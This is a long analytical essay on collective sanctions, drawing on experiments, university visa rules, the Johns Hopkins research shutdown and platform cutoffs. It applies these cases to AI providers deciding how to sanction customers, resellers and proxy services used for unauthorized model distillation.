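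The difficulty of the target may explain some of this variation. Rodriguez, Pfaff and Velez (2020) ran a game with 640 people from mining communities in Colombia's Pacific region, in which rewards depended on whether the group met an environmental target. Many groups met it, and some exceeded it. But when the reward barely exceeded the cost of compliance, cooperation could collapse, because people who expect others to give up have no reason to make an effort. Groups coped better with a hard target if they had already met easier ones. An AI provider that wants a company to reduce its flagged requests might therefore do better to tighten the limit in steps than to demand almost none from the start.

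Participants in Chapkovski's game could not leave their group. In real organizations, people who don't want to be punished for what others do can often leave, and the group can push out members who seem risky.

### Loans without joint liability

In group lending, borrowers must cover for anyone in their group who fails to repay. This should lead them to choose reliable partners and put pressure on those who fall behind. Bangladesh's Grameen Bank made the method famous, and economists often cite it as a success of collective liability.

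*Group versus individual liability* (Giné and Karlan, 2014) reports two randomized trials of group liability with the Green Bank of Caraga in the Philippines. In one trial, the bank removed group liability from randomly chosen groups that already had loans. In the other, it randomly assigned villages to loans with group or individual liability. Borrowers in both kinds of group continued to meet every week. *Group Versus Individual Liability in the Philippines*, a summary by J-PAL, a research network that specializes in such trials, gives the sample as 237 lending centers.

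Removing joint liability from existing groups did not increase default in the short or long run, and default did not differ between the two kinds of village. Giné and Karlan found that the existing groups without joint liability were larger after three years, possibly because joint liability had kept out people who were happy to repay their own loans but not a neighbor's. The bank's overall profitability did not change, according to Innovations for Poverty Action's *Group versus Individual Liability for Microfinance Borrowers in the Philippines*. However, borrowers released from joint liability put less into voluntary savings, perhaps because they no longer needed a reserve for other people's debts.

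These trials are more persuasive than the laboratory games because people had real loans to repay. The trial with existing groups has a weakness, since its borrowers had joined under joint liability and had already chosen partners they trusted. But the villages started under their assigned rule, and joint liability made no difference to default there either.

The trials kept the weekly meetings, so a borrower who missed a payment might still have had to face the neighbors. Embarrassment, rather than the shared penalty that economists had credited, may have led borrowers to repay. The trials suggest that a lender can drop joint liability if it keeps the meetings, but they didn't test what would happen if borrowers never saw each other. For an AI customer, the equivalent might be to show a team which of its requests the provider had flagged, without threatening to suspend the team.

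### When universities can lose the right to sponsor students

British universities face a much larger collective threat than anything in these experiments. A university needs a licence from the Home Office, the UK's interior ministry, to sponsor foreign students for visas. It can lose the licence if too many of its applicants are refused visas, or if too many of its students drop out or never enroll. The table gives the requirements, which depend on when a university applies for its annual assessment (UK Visas and Immigration, *Student sponsor compliance*, 2026).

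| Measure | Before June 1, 2026 | From June 1, 2026 | From June 1, 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visa applications refused | Below 10% | Below 5% | Below 5% |
| Students with visas who enroll | At least 90% | At least 95% | At least 95% |
| Enrolled students who complete the course | At least 85% | At least 85% | At least 90% |

A university that misses one requirement normally gets a red rating, an action plan of at least 12 months, a final warning, and a cut of at least 10% in the number of students it can sponsor. If it misses two requirements at once, or gets another red rating within its next five assessments, UK Visas and Immigration normally moves to revoke the licence. The university has 20 working days to respond but no right of appeal if it loses the licence. It also can't use the process to argue that officials wrongly refused a particular student's visa, so it is held responsible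 for decisions that officials make.

Many universities reacted before the stricter limits took effect. The Daily Star's *Several UK universities close door on Bangladeshi and Pakistani students* reports that London Metropolitan University stopped admitting students from Bangladesh, which accounted for 60% of its visa refusals, and that the University of Chester suspended recruitment from Pakistan until autumn 2026. *Who pays the price when universities cancel offers to protect refusal rates?* (Dickinson, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that about 15 universities are thought to have stopped recruiting from Pakistan.

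Other universities cancelled offers after students had applied for visas. If a university withdraws its sponsorship before officials decide the application, the case doesn't count toward its refusal rate. In the first half of 2026, 10.5% of study visa applications ended in withdrawal, up from 2.3% a year earlier and 0.4% in 2023. For applicants from Pakistan, the figure rose from 3% to 40.9%. Universities told the Financial Times that cancelled offers were the main cause. Dickinson quotes an online post by a man whose wife's university withdrew its sponsorship a week after she gave her fingerprints and photograph. She already had an unconditional offer and a bank loan. The university reportedly thought officials might refuse her a visa.

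Study visa applications from Pakistan have also fallen sharply, from 6,161 in April to June 2025 to 980 in the same months of 2026, a drop of 84% (Salmon, 2026, *A bad Q2 for student visas*). Applications from all countries fell by 31%. Universities' decisions can't explain the whole difference, because people are less likely to apply when they expect a refusal. Officials recently refused 39% of applicants from Pakistan and 21% from Nigeria but only 1% from China, according to Times Higher Education's *UK student visa refusal rates rise amid falling applicant numbers*.

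A university might stop recruiting from a whole country to stay within the refusal limit. Suppose 100 of its 1,000 applicants are from Pakistan and face a 39% refusal rate, while the other 900 face a 2% rate. The university can expect 57 refusals, or 5.7%, which is over the limit.

| What the university does | Applicants dropped | Dropped applicants who would have received a visa | Refusal rate |
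|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 5.7% |
| Drops only people who would have failed | 8 | 0 | 4.9% |
| Drops Pakistani applicants at random | 21 | About 13 | Just under 5% |
| Drops all Pakistani applicants | 100 | 61 | 2% |

A university that knew which applicants would be refused a visa would have to turn away only eight people. It doesn't know this, and the refusal rate for Pakistan has risen too quickly for it to rely on last year's figures. Turning away everyone from Pakistan is easy and leaves a comfortable margin, but it excludes 61 people who would have received a visa.

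Universities have also tried to judge applicants individually. In a survey by the British Universities International Liaison Association, they described stricter credibility checks, interviews and financial checks, as well as higher deposits, according to Times Higher Education's *Half of universities fear being sanctioned under new visa rules* (2026). Checks and interviews are the kind of scrutiny the threat should encourage, whereas higher deposits mostly exclude people with less money.

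The government wants to stop people from using student visas as a back door to immigration. Asylum claims by students have fallen by 45% in a year, according to the Home Office's *Buckinghamshire New University's student sponsor licence revoked* (2026). Claims would fall if universities had become better at judging applicants, but also if they had simply admitted fewer people from certain countries. The Home Office also warned more than 600,000 students in writing that it would refuse claims without merit. Salmon reports that people on graduate visas, which allow former students to stay and work, made 5,130 claims in the year ending June 2026, up from 2,295 the year before, so some of the problem may have moved to another type of visa.

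A severe threat doesn't guarantee good supervision. On December 3, 2026, the Home Office revoked Buckinghamshire New University's licence to sponsor international students because only 73% of its sponsored students had completed their courses, below the 85% required under the older rules. Inspectors also found serious weaknesses in how the university monitored attendance and kept records. Its licence had already been suspended in 2015, and its auditors had warned about poor oversight of visa compliance in its 2024–25 annual report (Kernohan, 2026, *Buckinghamshire New University sees international student sponsor licence revoked*).

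### The Johns Hopkins shutdown

In 2001, the US government stopped most human research at Johns Hopkins University after one volunteer died. Ellen Roche, a healthy 24-year-old laboratory technician, had inhaled the chemical hexamethonium in a study of how lungs resist asthma. On July 19, about seven weeks after her death, the Office for Human Research Protections (2001), the federal agency that oversees such studies, suspended the agreement that allowed the medical school and six related institutions to do federally funded research on people.

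The suspension halted about 2,400 studies, which involved 15,000 patients and volunteers and $300 million in federal funding, according to PBS NewsHour's *Research Halt*. Nearly all the researchers had no part in the asthma study. Hopkins called the decision "draconian", CBS News reported. The agency did allow research to continue for people already enrolled if stopping was against their interests.

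The asthma researchers had made serious mistakes. They missed published evidence linking hexamethonium to lung damage, and they gave it to more volunteers before reporting that the first had coughed and been short of breath for eight days. But most of the agency's findings concerned the university's review boards, the committees that must approve research on people. The boards did not discuss most new studies at their meetings, and the medical school's boards had no minutes for 18 of their last 21 meetings. By the agency's account, Roche's death revealed that the university had neglected its own supervision, so the sanction was more than a punishment of thousands of people for one researcher's error.

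The Office for Human Research Protections had also warned Hopkins about some of the same problems in a letter in October 2000. The Canadian medical journal CMAJ noted that regulators had been stopping research at other universities since 1998, including in Oklahoma, Alabama, North Carolina and Massachusetts. Hopkins still had not fixed its review system when Roche enrolled in the study, which suggests that the threat of a shutdown is not enough to make an institution do so.

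Hopkins responded to the shutdown very quickly. It promised to create more review boards, train their members and researchers, and write clearer consent forms, according to Bren (2001) in a magazine published by the Food and Drug Administration. Most research resumed within four days, under strict conditions. Such a short suspension did limited damage to innocent researchers, but the government had to lift it based on a plan, before anyone could know whether the new boards worked better.

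Critics argue that shutdowns like this one made review boards defensive. In the book *From Oversight to Overkill*, the physician Simon Whitney argues that boards came to protect their institutions from regulators, with delays and paperwork that did little for research participants. A board has good reason to do this, because thousands of other studies may stop if it approves one that kills someone, and nobody will hold it responsible for blocking one that would have saved lives.

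Roche's death raised serious concern about future research on both the medical and undergraduate campuses at Hopkins, according to the student newspaper, The Johns Hopkins News-Letter (2004). The government had exempted the undergraduate campus, Homewood, from the suspension (The Johns Hopkins News-Letter, 2002). The concern therefore extended to a campus that was not sanctioned, although that alone doesn't show that review there became more defensive.

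If review boards in general did become more defensive, Hopkins can't have started the trend. *Astralcodexten IRB history error* corrects a well-known review of Whitney's book for merging the Hopkins case with the earlier wave of shutdowns from 1998 to 2000. Boards at many universities were probably becoming more cautious before Roche died. It is hard to say whether Hopkins's boards became too cautious, because there are no good figures on how many worthwhile studies they blocked after 2001 or how many injuries they prevented.

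### Controlling people or keeping them out

An organization can reduce its risk of a collective sanction by changing how its members behave or who its members are. A university that interviews applicants about their study plans is trying to control misconduct, as is a review board that asks a researcher for evidence that a drug is safe. A university that rejects everyone from Pakistan is instead excluding people because they share a nationality with others who caused trouble. Expelling someone who broke the rules also removes a member, but it is ordinary internal policing.

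An organization may be tempted to exclude members when it can't tell which ones are misbehaving and loses little by turning some away. An AI provider's customer could easily be in this position. After a warning about one student's questions on chemical weapons, a tutoring company might search its logs to find the student. Or it might remove chemistry from the app, or close the accounts of all its free users, who bring in no money. All three responses would reduce the number of dangerous requests the provider receives, but only the search would let all the other students keep their chemistry lessons.

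The way a provider counts violations could make exclusion more or less attractive. British universities can remove a risky applicant from their refusal rate by withdrawing sponsorship in time. If a provider ignored violations from accounts that a customer had since closed, customers would have a similar reason to close suspicious accounts before finding out whether the user had done anything wrong. But if the provider always counted those violations, customers would get less credit for removing real offenders.

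None of this evidence comes from customers of AI companies, and differences in their situation could change the result. In Chapkovski's game, students broke the rule in a third to a half of their decisions, whereas serious misuse of a model may involve one user in thousands. The students had no manager who could dismiss them, as employees do. British universities and Johns Hopkins had no alternative to the government that threatened them, while a company that loses one AI model can often buy another. The experiments and cases are therefore not enough to estimate how much misuse a threat of suspension would prevent, or how many companies would respond by excluding harmless users.

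A provider could begin to tell whether a company is controlling its members by tracking ordinary requests as well as dangerous ones. Suppose a company sends 100,000 requests a month, of which the provider flags 50, and after a warning the flagged requests fall to ten. If the company still sends 95,000 requests, it has probably found the people responsible or persuaded them to stop. If it now sends only 20,000, the share of flagged requests is unchanged, and the company has mostly just cut off its users. The share could also fall because the company excluded a group that was riskier on average, so the provider would need safety identifiers to check whether users who had done nothing wrong still had access.

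## What happened when platforms cut off whole institutions?

Technology platforms can act much faster than the Home Office, which gives a university weeks to respond before revoking its licence. In April 2021, one developer announced by email that the whole University of Minnesota was banned from contributing to Linux, an operating system that runs most web servers and, in modified form, Android phones.

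### Linux and the University of Minnesota

Programmers propose changes, called patches, to the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. Senior developers called maintainers check the patches and accept or reject them. In August 2020, a research group at the University of Minnesota sent four patches under false names to find out whether maintainers would notice security flaws hidden in them. The group did not ask for the maintainers' consent.

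Greg Kroah-Hartman, who maintains the kernel's stable versions, gives a timeline of the affair in his talk slides, Greg KH (2024), *Trust and the Linux development model*. By this account, maintainers caught three of the patches. They accepted the fourth, which was meant to be harmful but turned out to be valid because the researchers had misunderstood the code.

The ban came only after another member of the group sent a faulty patch on April 6, 2021, this time from a university address. Kroah-Hartman thought it was part of the same experiment. The researcher replied that the patch came from a new bug-finding program, but Kroah-Hartman did not believe this explanation. In a message quoted by Tom's Hardware, he wrote that he would "have to ban all future contributions from your University". The university has five campuses, and very few people there had anything to do with the research.

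Kroah-Hartman also told maintainers to reject anything from a University of Minnesota email address unless the sender could prove that it fixed a real problem. In *Intentionally buggy commits for fame—and papers*, Edge (2021) calls the damage to the whole university's reputation "obviously unfair" but sees no workable alternative. One maintainer argued that ignoring the university's email addresses would protect the kernel more reliably than complaining to the university's ethics board.

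Blocking university addresses would not have stopped the deliberately flawed patches, because the researchers had sent them from outside addresses under invented names. The ban made more sense as a way to put pressure on the university, and that worked quickly. The computer science department suspended the research within a day or so. The Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that supports the project, then asked the university to identify every flawed patch, withdraw the resulting paper and make sure that future experiments on people had their consent. The researchers apologized on April 24 and withdrew the paper on April 26. The next day, the department published details of the patches and promised ethics training.

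The University of Minnesota also disclosed that a visiting student had sent four more patches from a private email address, which the Linux developers had missed (*Statement from Computer Science & Engineering confirming Linux Technical Advisory Board findings*, 2021). Levinson's argument for collective sanctions relies on this kind of inside knowledge.

### Reviewing the university's earlier work

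Kroah-Hartman initially planned to remove 190 of the university's earlier changes from the kernel and check another 68 by hand. In an open letter quoted in Phoronix's *University of Minnesota Linux "Hypocrite Commit" Researchers Publish Open Letter*, the researchers protested that the 190 changes addressed real bugs and had nothing to do with the experiment.

The Linux Foundation's Technical Advisory Board reviewed 435 accepted changes and found that 349 were correct and 39 needed fixing, according to *Linux Foundation Issues Frosty Final Judgment in UMN Scandal* (Tom's Hardware). Later changes had already fixed another 25. The remaining 22 no longer mattered, predated the research group, or were withdrawn at the author's request. In total, 64 changes, or about 15%, had contained errors. Kroah-Hartman gave a figure of about 20% in his slides, apparently because he counted every change that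 the board did not list as correct.

Errors are common across the whole kernel, which makes the 15% less alarming. By Kroah-Hartman's count, 17% of all kernel changes in 2021 were labeled as fixes for earlier ones. The two figures don't measure quite the same thing, and most of the Minnesota changes were small repairs to obscure parts of the code, where one might hope for fewer mistakes. Still, the review did not uncover a hidden campaign of sabotage.

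The Linux review also took a lot of work. More than 80 developers helped, and Kroah-Hartman reversed 37 changes, according to TechRadar's *More than 80 Linux devs called on to help to fix 'mess'*. An AI provider would have a similar amount of work if it had to reread everything a suspended customer had ever asked.

Pavel Machek, another kernel developer, objected that nobody at Minnesota had deceived anyone in 2021, and asked whether the developers owed the university an apology. In *Re: Report on University of Minnesota Breach-of-Trust Incident*, Kees Cook (2021), a member of the advisory board, conceded that Kroah-Hartman's wording could have separated deliberate flaws from honest mistakes more clearly, but he defended the review as a precaution and left the question of an apology to Kroah-Hartman. The ban responded to a real offense, but the patch that triggered it seems to have been poor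 work rather than a deliberate flaw. A provider could easily make the same mistake by seeing bad intent in a few odd requests from a customer that had once broken the rules.

In November 2021, one of the university's professors asked whether the group could start sending patches again, and Kroah-Hartman and Cook refused. Patches began arriving from university addresses in December anyway, and developers soon noticed they were wrong. On January 28, 2022, Greg KH (2022) replied to one with a reminder that the university was "still not allowed to contribute". By Kroah-Hartman's account, the university admitted in February that it had never carried out the training.

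Nine months of exclusion had evidently not made the university supervise its researchers, even though it had promised to and had a strong reason to keep the promise. This may be partly because the people who wanted to send patches were not the people who had to organize the training. The Linux developers did change their own rules. The guidelines in Cook (2022), *Documentation/process*, which Kroah-Hartman helped write, set out what the project expects of researchers and require developers to opt in to experiments on their behavior, so future researchers can no longer say they didn't know the rules.

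### JSTOR and MIT

JSTOR is a nonprofit digital library that licenses academic journals to more than 10,000 institutions. In the autumn of 2010, somebody at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) began downloading hundreds of thousands of articles from JSTOR. MIT later asked a panel to review its role, and the panel's *Report to the President* (Abelson, Diamond and colleagues, 2013) describes how JSTOR's blocks grew.

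| Date | What JSTOR blocked | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| September 25, 2010 | One network address | The downloading continued from another address |
| September 26 | A range of 256 addresses | MIT blamed a guest and did not expect a repeat, so JSTOR restored access the next day |
| October 9 | All of MIT | The downloading stopped, and JSTOR restored access on October 12 |
| December 26 | The range used by one building | The downloading continued from an address outside the range |

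JSTOR blocked the entire campus mainly to protect its service. In September, the downloader had taken more than 450,000 articles in 11 hours and overloaded a server. In October, half the servers in one data center failed, and JSTOR's engineers feared a worldwide outage. The requests came from one machine but seemed to come from thousands, so JSTOR could not block only the downloader, and delay put other subscribers' service at risk. It acted fast enough to limit the October loss to about 8,000 articles.

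The downloader was Aaron Swartz, a programmer and activist who had a fellowship at Harvard but was not a student or employee of MIT. At the time, visitors could join MIT's network by giving a name and an email address, and any computer on the network could open JSTOR. Swartz registered under false names with throwaway email addresses. When MIT blocked his laptop's hardware address, he changed it. MIT did not know who was responsible until the police arrested Swartz in January 2011.

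MIT therefore could not discipline the offender, but it could control its network, and its license required it to make "reasonable efforts" to protect the database. Because of the October shutdown, MIT decided to limit JSTOR access to its own faculty, students and staff. It was ready to make the change that month, but JSTOR asked it to wait. JSTOR wanted to add a message to its website explaining the new procedure to users, and the message would not be ready until after December 18.

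The delay gave Swartz time to download more than 4.3 million articles before the arrest. The downloads had resumed in late November, slowly enough that JSTOR did not notice for about a month. When it did, on December 26, it emailed library staff who were on holiday or unpaid leave and did not read the messages until January 3. The next morning, a network engineer traced the connection to a basement closet and found a laptop under a cardboard box. MIT's stricter access system went live on January 10. Federal prosecutors charged Swartz with several felonies, and Swartz died by suicide in January 2013 while the case was pending.

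The shutdown persuaded MIT to tighten its controls, as the theory of collective sanctions predicts, but MIT did so by limiting access for guests, who since January 2011 have been able to open JSTOR only on certain computers in its libraries. Excluding Swartz's downloads, the MIT community downloaded about 229,000 articles in 2010 and 126,000 in 2011, a fall of 45%. Abelson and colleagues think it plausible that the new restrictions explain the drop. If so, many of the lost downloads would probably have been ordinary reading by visitors, which nobody had complained about.

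MIT dealt well with people it could identify. Its libraries handled 65 cases of excessive downloading that academic year, and a warning email almost always ended the problem. Most cases involved stolen MIT passwords, so the account's owner only had to choose a new one.

### Apple and Facebook

Apple normally checks every iPhone app before people can install it from the App Store. But it gives companies that write apps for their own staff an enterprise certificate, a digital signature that lets those apps run without Apple's approval.

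From 2016, Facebook used the exception to distribute an app called Facebook Research to the public. It paid teenagers, some as young as 13, and adults $20 a month to install the app, which collected sensitive details about what they did on their phones, according to MacRumors' *Apple Shut Down All of Facebook's Internal Apps When Revoking Enterprise Certificate* (2019). Apple had already banned Facebook from gathering data through an earlier app.

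Apple revoked Facebook's certificate on January 30, 2019. Everything Facebook had signed with it stopped working, including apps that employees used to arrange transport, test unreleased software and order lunch, as TidBITS's *Apple Shuts Down Facebook’s Internal Apps Due to Flagrant Policy Violations* (2019) describes. Apple accused Facebook of a "clear breach" of their agreement, in a statement quoted in Silicon Republic's *Apple cripples internal apps at Facebook following violations* (2019).

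Apple's penalty against Facebook was broad partly because one certificate covered both the offending app and internal apps such as the lunch menu. An AI customer that runs all its products on one API key takes the same risk. The broad penalty also suited Apple because it disrupted Facebook's work without annoying the hundreds of millions of iPhone owners who used Facebook's main app, which stayed in the App Store.

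Facebook itself had run the research program for years, so Apple was right to target the company as a whole, even if most of the staff who lost their apps knew nothing about the research. Apple restored the internal apps within about two days.

Facebook stopped distributing the research app on iPhones. Later in 2019, it launched a replacement for adults only on Android phones, which Apple does not control. Facebook thus kept paying people for data about their phone use, but with stricter limits. It is hard to say how much of the change Apple caused, because journalists and members of Congress were criticizing the program at the same time.

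### Microsoft and a unit of Israel's defense ministry

A platform can sometimes cut off only the part of an organization that broke its rules. In August 2025, the Guardian and two Israeli publications, +972 Magazine and Local Call, reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence agency, was storing recordings of vast numbers of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's Azure cloud service. Microsoft's terms forbid using its technology for mass surveillance of civilians.

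Microsoft opened a review. Brad Smith, its president, told employees on September 25 that the company had found evidence supporting parts of the reporting and had disabled certain cloud storage and AI services for one unit of the ministry. In the review, Microsoft relied on its own business records and did not read the customer's data. It continued to provide cybersecurity and other services to the rest of the ministry.

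Microsoft could be this precise because the ministry's use of Azure was divided into separate subscriptions, much as an AI customer can divide its account into workspaces. It did not need to know which officers had ordered or carried out the surveillance. The narrow cutoff also let Microsoft keep most of a government contract. Some of its employees, who had campaigned for it to stop working with the Israeli military altogether, considered the decision inadequate.

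The Guardian reported that the unit moved the recordings out of Microsoft's data center in the Netherlands within days of the first article. It also reported that, according to intelligence sources, the unit planned to move them to Amazon's cloud. If that is right, Microsoft ended its own part in the surveillance, but the surveillance probably continued. A wider cutoff would have hurt the ministry more and might have given it a stronger reason to restrain the unit. It would also have taken security software away from people who had nothing to do with the recordings.

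### Cox, Sony and the shared internet connection

Internet providers have faced the opposite complaint, that they cut off too few customers. The Digital Millennium Copyright Act, a 1998 US law, protects an internet provider from damages for its customers' copyright infringement only if it has a reasonable policy of cutting off repeat infringers "in appropriate circumstances".

In 2018, Sony and other music companies sued Cox Communications, an internet provider with about six million customers. They had sent Cox more than 160,000 notices about customers illegally sharing music in 2013 and 2014. Over the same period, Cox disconnected 32 customers for infringement and hundreds of thousands for not paying their bills. A jury ordered Cox to pay $1 billion in 2019. An appeals court threw out the award in 2024 but agreed that Cox was liable for contributing to the infringement.

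The music companies argued that Cox knew which accounts people were using to infringe and kept selling internet service to those customers anyway. On this view, a provider that has received several notices about the same connection is no longer a neutral carrier, because it can warn the customer, suspend the service or end it. If it does nothing because it wants the monthly fee, it should share the blame. Cox had made this argument easier by disconnecting so few people, and some of its staff had written contemptuously about the copyright law in internal emails.

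Cox replied that a notice identifies only a connection, not the person using it. Disconnecting a line because of one teenager's or one patient's downloads could cut off a whole family or hospital. Cox also sold connections to universities and smaller internet providers, each with possibly thousands of users. If a court could impose ruinous damages for keeping a customer after a few notices, the safest policy would be to disconnect everyone who shared the line.

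As with AI customers, a fixed limit on notices would be hardest on large institutions, even careful ones. When the Supreme Court heard the case in December 2025, Justice Samuel Alito raised the example of a university with 50,000 students.

The court ruled unanimously for Cox in March 2026. Justice Clarence Thomas, writing for seven of the nine justices, held that a company is liable for contributing to its customers' infringement only if it intended them to use its service to infringe. The music companies would have had to show that Cox encouraged the infringement or sold a service tailored to it. A company is not liable just because it knows that some customers infringe and fails to disconnect them. The 1998 law did not change this, because it gives providers a defense and does not create liability.

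Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined by Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, agreed that Cox should win but thought the majority had narrowed the law too much. If providers are rarely liable, they have little need for the 1998 law's protection and therefore little reason to act against repeat infringers.

The decision removes much of the legal pressure on internet providers to impose collective sanctions for copyright infringement. They can still disconnect customers who break their contracts. The decision also doesn't settle what an AI provider owes victims of misuse, because a model writes the harmful answer, while Cox only carried other people's files.

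### Four cutoffs compared

The four cutoffs are well known because they were unusually dramatic or well documented, so they can't show how often cutting off an institution works. Successful warnings, such as MIT's emails to people who downloaded too much, rarely make the news.

| Case | Could the platform identify the individual? | Did the institution control that person? | Was the penalty reversible? | Did conduct change? |
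|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linux and Minnesota | Not at first, because of the false names, but yes by the time of the ban | Yes | Yes, but it was still in force nine months later | The deceptive experiment ended, but faulty patches kept coming |
| JSTOR and MIT | No | No, though MIT controlled the network | Yes, and it ended after three days | The downloading stopped, then resumed more slowly |
| Apple and Facebook | It did not need to, because the company ran the program | Yes | Yes, and it ended within about two days | Facebook left iPhones and launched an adults-only version on Android |
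| Microsoft and the ministry | It identified the unit but no individuals | Yes | Yes, in principle | The unit reportedly moved its data elsewhere |

An institution's authority over its members helped less than one might expect. Minnesota employed or taught the people responsible but still failed to train them. MIT had no authority over Swartz, but it owned the network and could change who had access. Similarly, an AI customer that runs a public app often has no authority over its users but can control who has access.

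The short penalties spared innocent people much trouble, but the platforms lifted them before they could know whether anything had changed. JSTOR restored MIT's access in September on an assurance that proved wrong within two weeks. In October, it relied on spotting the next attempt itself, but took a month to notice it. The Linux developers waited for the University of Minnesota to keep its promises, which gave them better information about the university but prolonged the ban for everyone else there. A platform could avoid some of this by immediately restoring most members' access and keeping the restriction only on the part of the institution where the trouble began, which at Minnesota was the research group.

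Every offender also had another way to continue. The Minnesota researchers could use private email addresses, Swartz could change network addresses, Facebook could turn to Android, and the Israeli unit could hire another cloud company. A broader penalty prevented few of these workarounds, and even the block on all of MIT held Swartz back only while it lasted.

MIT carried out the search that ended the downloading while most of the university still had access to JSTOR. JSTOR had asked MIT in December to make every effort to identify the person responsible, and an engineer found the laptop in a closet within a day of the library staff's return to work. The October cutoff may have made MIT take this request more seriously. But MIT had already traced the downloads to the right building in October, and nobody checked the closet then.

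## Does cutting off a reseller stop the misuse behind it?

MIT gained nothing from the downloads made through its network, so it had good reason to help find the laptop. A reseller of AI models is also an intermediary between the offender and the provider, but it has less reason to help because it earns money from all the usage it sells, including misuse.

Suppose a reseller earns $100,000 a month in profit, including $20,000 from one customer who is breaking the provider's rules. If the sanction is a month without access, the reseller gains by dropping this customer only if it thinks the chance of being sanctioned that month is above 20%. If the customer brings in only $20, almost any risk is enough to justify dropping them. The threat therefore gives the reseller the least reason to drop its heaviest users, and some kinds of misuse require very heavy use.

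The reseller may also know each customer's name, payment card and network address, while the provider sees only the reseller's own account. The customers are strangers who buy access from the same website, so they can't notice one another's misuse as a firm's employees might notice a colleague's, and only the reseller can police them.

### Resellers with and without permission

Anthropic and OpenAI both forbid customers from reselling access without approval. Approved sellers, mainly the big cloud platforms, accept duties in return. For example, Google's resellers must pass safety terms on to certain customers.

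*Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, compares what each kind of intermediary knows and wants. The last column of the table adds what each would lose in a cutoff.

| Intermediary | What it can see | Its incentive | What it would lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud platform, such as AWS | Prompts, identities, network addresses and patterns of use | To offer many companies' models and promise customers privacy | A large, legitimate business in that provider's models |
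| Routing service, such as OpenRouter, which sends each request to one of many models | Who its customers are, which the model's provider often can't see | To process as many requests as possible | One of its main products |
| Unauthorized proxy service | Anything from full prompts to almost nothing, depending on its role | To hide its customers | A batch of accounts that it can replace |

Companies can also run free routing software on their own machines. In that case there is no intermediary to threaten.

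CNAS says routing services have little incentive to stop misuse because they have no formal relationship with the companies that make the models. But the services depend on continued access to US models, which CNAS expects will make them cooperate. An explicit threat to cut off a routing service could therefore work much as it does with an employer, because the service has a business to protect and can identify the customer. The same threat has little force against an unauthorized proxy.

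### The distillation campaigns

The best-documented misuse through resellers is illicit distillation, the unauthorized copying of a rival's model by training on its answers. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused three Chinese laboratories of generating more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 150,000 to DeepSeek.

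Anthropic doesn't sell access in China, so the laboratories went through proxy services. One proxy network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the laboratories' requests with those of unrelated customers. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns* adds that when Anthropic banned an account, another replaced it within hours.

None of the three companies had responded publicly or to journalists when TechInformed reported the accusations. Anthropic competes with all of them, and outsiders can't inspect the account data behind its conclusions. However, it says that in some cases other companies saw the same actors on their own services. OpenAI has also accused Chinese companies by name, and Google has described similar campaigns without naming anyone.

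The bans did not end the campaigns. In June, Anthropic told US lawmakers that operators affiliated with Alibaba had used more than 25,000 fraudulent accounts to generate 28.8 million exchanges in about six weeks (Uren, 2026, *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*). By September, Anthropic was accusing seven Chinese laboratories and put Alibaba's total at over 151 million exchanges between May and July. Some of the increase may reflect better detection, but these figures show little sign that the earlier bans deterred the laboratories.

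According to Anthropic's September report, Alibaba had two main pools of accounts. When Anthropic banned the first, which had nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to the second. Some accounts in the second pool also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, so rival companies were apparently buying from the same proxy network. MiniMax set up its own proxy service through a shell company. The service sold access to Anthropic's and OpenAI's models but not MiniMax's, and Anthropic believes its purpose was to collect customers' conversations for training.

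Misuse other than distillation can also continue after a ban. In May 2026, Anthropic investigated a platform that gave dozens of life scientists in unsupported regions covert access to Claude. One of them had asked for help with a grant application for research to make the chikungunya virus spread more easily and evade immunity. Anthropic banned the associated accounts and worked with partners to take down the networks that had hidden where the requests came from. The operator was back within days. Within weeks, it was using ordinary consumer subscriptions under new identities, and the platform's customers were still reaching Claude through other companies that kept no record of prompts.

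Anthropic now tries to trace proxy accounts to the organization behind them so that it can act against everything the organization uses. This is the easier kind of collective sanction, since the organization directed the misuse. But its effectiveness depends on how well Anthropic can recognize the organization when it returns under another name.

### Why a ban costs the proxy so little

The proxy services have many ordinary customers who keep them in business. Uren lists professors, students, programmers and hobbyists, who may pay 70% to 90% less than the official price. In one Beijing office building, six of about 30 tenants sell access to Claude and similar models, according to an occupant quoted in The Information's *How China’s Token Resellers Create an Anthropic Gray Market*.

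An honest reseller could not offer such discounts. Proxy operators collect free trial credits in bulk, split one subscription among several people, and sometimes charge for an expensive model while supplying a cheap one. Some also sell records of their customers' conversations to companies that want them for training. A distiller can therefore get training data from a proxy without ever sending a request through it.

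Operators plan for bans. CNAS found that CloseAI, a large proxy service, lists a "ban cost" among its operating expenses. For a proxy service, the cost of a suspension (*V* in the simple model of a firm's decision) is roughly the price of new accounts plus the business lost while setting them up, and the service can add that to its customers' bills.

A provider can raise the cost per exchange of using fraudulent accounts by banning them sooner. At the peak of the Alibaba campaign, more than 3,500 accounts generated nearly 3 million exchanges a day, or about 857 each. If an account costs $10 to set up (an invented figure) and is used at that rate, each exchange costs about 1.2 cents if the account is banned after one day, compared with about 0.04 cents if it lasts 30 days.

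| Time before the ban | Exchanges per account | Setup cost per 1,000 exchanges |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 25,700 | $0.39 |
| One day | 857 | $12 |
| Two hours | 71 | $140 |

The operator could respond by sending requests faster, though that would make the account easier to spot. Even so, a provider that bans 25,000 accounts after a month achieves much less than one that bans the same number on their first day, and the total number of bans doesn't show this difference.

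### What worked better than bans

In October 2026, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) estimated from early evidence that new methods had cut the amount of data distillers harvested by 90% to 99%. The figure refers to reasoning, the working that Claude writes before it answers, according to Reuters' *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026). It doesn't measure how many ordinary answers distillers still collected, or how much other misuse passed through the same proxies.

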